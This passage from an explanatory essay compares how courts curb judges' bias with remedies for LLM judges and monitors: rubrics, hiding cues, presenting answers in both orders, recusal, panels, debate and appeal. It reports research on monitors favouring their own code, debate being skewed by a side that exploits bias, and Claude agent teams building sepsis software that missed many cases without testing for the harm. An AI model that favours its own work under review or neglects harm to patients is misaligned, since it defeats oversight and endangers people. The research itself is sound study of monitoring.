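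A guideline limits the decision itself, so it can work even if the judge is still biased. In US federal courts, a table gives a range of prison terms based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. For an offence at level 20 and little or no criminal record, the range is 33 to 41 months. If a judge stays within that range, a prosecutor's demand can shift the sentence by at most 8 months, however strongly it anchors the judge.

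A damages schedule can leave even less room. Under the US scheme for injured federal workers, someone who loses an arm receives a fixed share of their pay for 312 weeks. If the judge in the case of the schoolteacher who lost his arm had been bound by such a schedule, he or she would have had little reason to consider the $10 million demand. But a schedule also ignores real differences, such as how much pain two people suffer from the same injury.

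Guidelines don't eliminate bias. An anchor or a sympathetic defendant can still influence the factual findings that determine which sentencing range applies. US judges can also depart from that range. Wistrich and Rachlinski cite studies in which White defendants received sentences below the guideline range much more often than Black defendants, even for identical crimes.

The numbers in a rule can be anchors. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that legal caps on damages influenced judges even when the cap was far above any award they were likely to make. The unit can matter too. In one experiment, judges who sentenced in years gave about nine years, while those who sentenced in months gave about 63 months, or just over five years. A guideline that fixes the unit removes that difference between judges, but they may then all share the same bias.

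### Rubrics for LLM judges

The usual guideline for an LLM judge is a rubric, a written description of what each score means or what a good answer must contain. Developers often test a rubric by checking whether it makes the model agree more with human markers, but a rubric can increase agreement without reducing bias. For example, a rubric might raise agreement from 80 to 90 verdicts in 100, while an irrelevant cue changes 12 verdicts in 100 both with and without the rubric.

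Kapetanovic and colleagues had their judges give scores from 0 to 5 because earlier work had found that this scale gave the best agreement between models and people. They also gave the judges a rubric that divided the scale into bands, from "unacceptable" below 1 to "excellent" at 5. An earlier score still lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges.

The rubric may still have reduced the judges' bias. To find out, researchers would have to run every case four times, with and without the rubric and with and without the cue, and check whether the cue shifts the verdict less when the rubric is present. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a rubric in every condition, so their experiment can't show whether it reduced the bias.

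A rubric with bands also constrains a judge much less than a sentencing table does. The table gives a range once the judge has settled the facts, but a judge using bands can choose any score and then describe the answer to match. The summary's average score fell from 4.25 to 3.82, which moved it from "very good" to "good".

Brown and colleagues' evidence checklist is closer to a real constraint, because the judge had to cite an observation for each requirement. Yet harmful flips fell only from 18% to 16%. Two runs without the checklist suggest why. In one, an agent sorted files into folders. After a false claim of failure, the judge confirmed that all 21 files had moved and called the placements "debatable" but "mostly reasonable". It then marked the requirement for correct sorting as unmet and rated the work 45% complete. Having to cite evidence wouldn't have prevented this, because the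 judge already had the evidence and interpreted it more harshly.

In the other run, the task required three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of keystrokes) for a text editor. The judge gave the work 100 out of 100 without the note. With the note, it confirmed that the macros met the stated requirements, but it also required each macro to do something meaningful and lowered the score to 88. The evidence checklist could not prevent this because it asked the judge to work out the requirements itself. A rubric written in advance by the developer could have ruled out the extra requirement.

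A developer could copy the sentencing table more closely by having a program calculate the score from the judge's answers to specific questions. With ten yes/no questions worth half a point each, an earlier score can lower the total only by leading the judge to answer "no" where "yes" is correct, and a person can check that answer. But this works less well when one "no" fails the whole piece of work, because each added question is another chance for the judge to accept a false claim of failure.

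## Changing the procedure: exclusion, recusal, panels and appeal

A judge given a warning or a rubric still sees the irrelevant cue. Courts can also keep the cue from the judge, give the case to a different judge, or have other judges check the result. Some of these procedures are much easier with models than with people, because a developer controls everything a model reads and can start again with a judge that remembers nothing.

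### Keeping the cue away from the judge

In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes evidence has already seen it. *Blinking on the Bench* therefore proposes dividing each case between two judges, so that the judge who hears a $10 million demand at a settlement conference doesn't also set the damages. The main drawback is the cost of assigning two judges to every case.

Handing a case to a second judge helps only if that judge doesn't see the excluded evidence. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos in which judges read about a man who poured petrol on smouldering leaves, was badly burned and sued the maker of the petrol can. Some of the judges also read that the maker had later sent its customers a safety warning, and that another judge had excluded this evidence and then fallen ill, so they were taking over the case. Of the judges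 who read about the warning, 25% held the maker liable, while none of the others did.

For an LLM judge, the equivalent of exclusion is to delete the cue from the prompt. Researchers have tested this many times, because most experiments on bias use the prompt without the cue as their baseline.

Hiding an author's name is just as easy, but the writing may still reveal who the author is. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and that this ability is linked to a preference for that text.

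*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) compares hiding information from LLM judges to clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received. In the experiment, a model answered a question, read six other people's supposed answers, and then answered again. Six LLM judges rated the final answer twice, once on its own and once with the six other answers visible.

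On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the other answers it could see were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o, did the reverse, and one judge's ratings hardly changed. A developer therefore couldn't correct every judge's scores in the same way, but hiding the other answers works for all of them.

### The cost of hiding useful information

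Some context makes a judge more accurate. Guerra and colleagues also had four of the judges rate answers known to be right or wrong. The judges gave the right answers a high rating (4 or 5) 73.3% of the time without a reference answer and 97.5% with one. The average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. A developer who showed a judge only the work itself would lose this benefit.

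The difficult cases involve items that can either help or mislead, such as a reviewer's note. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer blind, then see the context and report whether its rating changes, but they have not tested this. If both ratings are made in one conversation, the blind rating could become an anchor for the second. A safer version would use two separate conversations and have a program compare the ratings, so that a person could look at the cases where they differ.

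### One conversation per item

An asylum judge can't forget the previous applicant, but a developer can stop earlier verdicts from affecting a model by giving each item its own conversation. Temkit recommends this whenever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Separate conversations are more expensive because a long shared one lets the developer reuse text that the model has already processed.

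For developers who can't do this, Temkit recommends mixing items that probably deserve a "yes" with items that probably deserve a "no". When three small models judged 21 items in a row, "no" verdicts rose if the good items came first, but not if good and bad items alternated. Part of that rise was to be expected.

Alternating the items did not remove the bias. The models' verdicts still differed from those they gave in fresh conversations (Cohen's d = −0.46). Temkit interprets this as a general shift toward "no", though the direction is uncertain for the same reason as in the main experiment.

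The advice is also hard to apply, because a developer who knew which items deserved a "yes" would have little need for a judge. Shuffling the items is easier and makes long runs of good or bad ones less likely. Temkit also suggests using separate conversations only for the items the model is least certain about, since a history affects those most. A developer could identify them from the model's token probabilities.

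### Showing both orders

An LLM judge can compare the same two answers twice, once in each order, whereas a court can't easily hear a case again in a different order. The usual rule is to accept the verdict if the same answer wins both times and otherwise call the pair a tie.

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 100 pairs of answers, and each model's answer is better in 50 of them. In 84 pairs, 42 for each model, the judge picks the better answer regardless of which comes first. In the other 16, it picks whichever answer comes first.

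| Order | New model wins | Old model wins | Ties | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model always first | 58 | 42 | 0 | 92 |
| New model always second | 42 | 58 | 0 | 92 |
| Both orders | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84 |

Judging each pair in both orders makes the comparison between the models fair. But the number of correct verdicts falls from 92 to 84, because the judge had been right by luck in half of the 16 pairs that are now ties. Fair totals are enough for a leaderboard, but a tie doesn't help a program that has to choose one answer each time.

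*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in its main test but made no clear difference for three other models. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs with clear right answers, the rule lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because many of the verdicts it turned into ties had been correct. A prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning produced fewer ties because it made the judge's verdicts more consistent.

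The newest LLM judges may not need this safeguard, since Lukassen and colleagues found little position bias in them. But *BayesJudge* found strong bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a reason to test the judge on the actual task.

A test for position bias has to use realistic answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges from DeepSeek and Anthropic pairs of identical plain answers, and they correctly called every pair a tie. But the order affected their verdicts when only one answer had what looked like a citation. A developer who had tested only the identical pairs would have found no position bias.

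The same method could work for the order of evidence within a case. A developer could give a model the incriminating evidence first in one conversation and last in another, then average the two guilt ratings. Six pieces of evidence can be ordered in 720 ways, so the developer would have to use a random sample of orders.

### Recusal

A judge who has a personal stake in a case, or has already taken part in it, may have to step aside. For a model that has to evaluate its own work, the mildest form of recusal is to move the work to a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used a new conversation as their baseline, and the monitor was much better at judging its own code there. Changing the conversation made more difference than hiding the author's name.

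Even in a new conversation, a model may prefer writing that resembles its own. Khullar and colleagues cite research by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models also favoured the output of related models. Using a judge from a different developer is therefore a stronger form of recusal.

Even then, the new judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 items that a typed decision model had judged wrongly with high confidence. The LLM judges repeated the mistake in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Human markers may have disagreed on some of these items, so the true overlap could be smaller. But replacing the decision model with one of the LLM judges would have corrected few of these errors.

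### Checking past decisions before using them

Courts follow precedent so that similar cases get similar results, and a higher court can overrule a precedent it considers wrong. A program that shows past decisions to an LLM judge usually has no such check, so a wrongly recorded approval can lead to another wrong approval. Yao and colleagues tested a remedy in which a model decides each past case again without seeing the recorded decision, and the new decision replaces the recorded one before the judge sees the case.

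They built a database of past cases under the policies of invented organisations and reversed up to half of the recorded decisions. DeepSeek then judged 34 borderline requests, each with the three past cases that a keyword search ranked highest. Either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the past cases, in some versions all of them and in others only the doubtful ones.

The remedy missed its planned target, which was to reduce the influence of wrong decisions by at least 70% when a quarter of the records were reversed at random. The four versions reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and each estimate was uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. This measure also includes the influence of new mistakes that the checking model introduced.

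An additional analysis counted only movement toward the decisions the researchers had reversed. The table shows the results, in percentage points, with a quarter of the records reversed.

| What DeepSeek saw | Records reversed at random | Reversals aimed at the cases the search ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions, unchecked | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Decisions from the checking model | −2.0 to 9.8 across both columns | −2.0 to 9.8 across both columns |
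| No decisions, only the facts | 2.9 | 16.7 |

Checking removed most of the effect of the reversed records but introduced some new errors. Deleting the decisions needs no additional model and worked about as well when the reversals were random, but checking worked better when the reversals affected the cases that DeepSeek was most likely to see.

None of this removes the effect of the past cases' facts, which made DeepSeek less likely to approve a request when those cases deserved approval. Leaving out past cases would remove both effects but might also remove some useful guidance. On 24 requests that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases and 93.8% with three correctly decided ones. Those three always had the same right answer as the new request, so they were about as helpful as past cases can be.

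### Why a panel should make fewer mistakes

Appeals courts usually sit in panels, partly because one judge may notice what another has missed. The mathematical argument for panels dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

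The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, and with nine such judges the figure rises to 98%.

Now suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but an irrelevant cue misleads all of them in the same 10% of cases. In the remaining cases, each judge is right 89% of the time, independently of the others. Three judges then reach the right verdict in 87% of all cases and nine judges in 90%. Adding more judges can't raise the figure above 90%, because the whole panel is wrong whenever the cue appears.

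The same limit applies to scores and sentences. In the earlier example of a court with a bias of 6 months and noise of 8 months, the mean squared error was 100. Averaging the sentences of four independent judges divides only the noise term by four:

6² + 8² / 4 = 36 + 16 = 52

No number of judges can bring the error below 36 unless their biases differ.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent LLM judges are. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then converted the overlap between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

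effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the better judges recovered little of the missing accuracy.

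Comparing a panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, since a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. Kohli's figures imply that the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average. The test also used questions that people often disagree about. By the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at 5.79 votes, which suggests that people's errors overlapped much less than the models' errors.

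All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on about 9% of them. If the models had judged independently, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors. Anyone who treats the ten votes on each item as independent will also be too confident about which of two models is better. In that study, the true margin of error was about 1.7 times as wide as the margin calculated by assuming independence.

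These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, but other evidence suggests that panels would have the same weakness when an irrelevant cue causes the mistakes. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, the particular rewrite explained 90% of the variation in whether an LLM judge's verdict changed. If the same rewrites mislead nearly every judge, a majority vote won't help much.

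### When the judges discuss the case

Members of a human panel can correct one another through discussion, but discussion also makes their votes less independent. Guerra and colleagues found that wrong answers from peers worsened models' answers more than correct ones improved them. They used another model to estimate the chance that an answer to a question about a common misconception supported a particular false claim. The estimated chance was 14% when the model simply answered again, 9% after it read six correct answers, and 33% after it read six wrong ones.

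Debate is a more structured form of discussion. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge two answers and encouraged another to disagree as it criticised the verdict. The judge could then revise its verdict, and this continued for three rounds. They also used what they call a meta-judge, a model that read the verdicts of several models that had judged the answers separately, then gave its own.

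The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers added an irrelevant cue or changed the procedure. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the critic and the meta-judge, and the answers came from MT-Bench.

| Change | Single judge | After three rounds of debate | Meta-judge with four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 82% | 72% | 83% |
| Padding one answer | 75% | 70% | 77% |
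| Claiming that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Having the judge solve the task first | 88% | 72% | 87% |

Debate made the verdicts less stable in all four tests, and most of the drop came in the first round. The other combinations of judge and critic showed the same general pattern. The meta-judge was about as stable as a single judge, which fits the idea that opinions are more useful when judges form them separately.

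Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. They may be right, but their measure counts every changed verdict and doesn't subtract the changes that a rerun alone would produce. A debate has more steps at which chance can affect the verdict, so some of the extra changes could be noise.

A debate can reduce a judge's bias if the critic doesn't share it. When GPT-4o-mini judged alone, 79% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. That fell to 65% when it debated another copy of itself, but rose to 83% with a critic modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. A developer would need to find such a critic for each bias.

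Some researchers hope that people will be able to supervise very capable AI systems by listening to two sides argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested people as judges of debates, in most of which one side tried to exploit a bias. The judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the debates where neither side tried to exploit a bias, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Averaged over the two orders, the judges did little better than guessing, so the debates hardly protected them from error.

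### Appeal and second opinions

Guthrie says that correcting mistakes is a large part of the purpose of appeals courts, but they correct relatively few. *Blinking on the Bench* cites estimates that about 20% of US federal district court cases reach an appeal and that appeals courts reversed about 16% of those in 1990, which implies that roughly 3% of judgments change. Appeals courts also defer to the trial judge on the many rulings that involve discretion.

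The simplest equivalent for an LLM judge is to show a second judge the first verdict and ask for a review. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested this by having six models review their own verdicts. Nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. GPT-4o lost only 0.01 on the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but the review doubled the number of model calls.

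The reviewer in this test was the same model that gave the first verdict, and it could also see that verdict. This combined two procedures that should be separate. Seeing earlier labels is known to make a second judge more likely to repeat the same mistakes. In a better appeal, a different model would decide the case without seeing the first verdict, and a program would then compare the two verdicts. That is closer to a new trial than to an ordinary appeal, where the higher court starts from the lower court's decision.

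New evidence may matter more than a second reading. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals in online commerce. The 19 that succeeded involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others. The sample is very small, and reviewers may document more work when they overturn a decision. But the result fits the experiment with experts' notes, in which many of the agentic judge's best corrections came from a decisive new check. An appeal judge that can run code or open files therefore has a better chance of finding a mistake than one that only rereads the verdict.

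### Making one judge responsible

Adding reviewers can also make each reviewer less careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Someone who would act if they were alone may do nothing in a group because they assume the problem is someone else's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude agents that built software together.

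In one task, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27:

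(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams of one manager and eight programmers built software that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

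Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews did not reliably close the gap. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably help either. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file.

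Transcripts of the work support the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the single agent's estimated advantage from 24 points to 4. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the difference. In another task, where agents built a news recommender, the behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. All the agents were Claude models.

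These teams wrote software rather than judging it, but monitors could have the same problem if each one checks a single step and leaves the overall result to the others. A developer could make one monitor responsible for the final verdict, let it test the whole system, and give it the power to block an action. The experiments on software teams make this design reasonable to try, but they did not test it on a panel of monitors.
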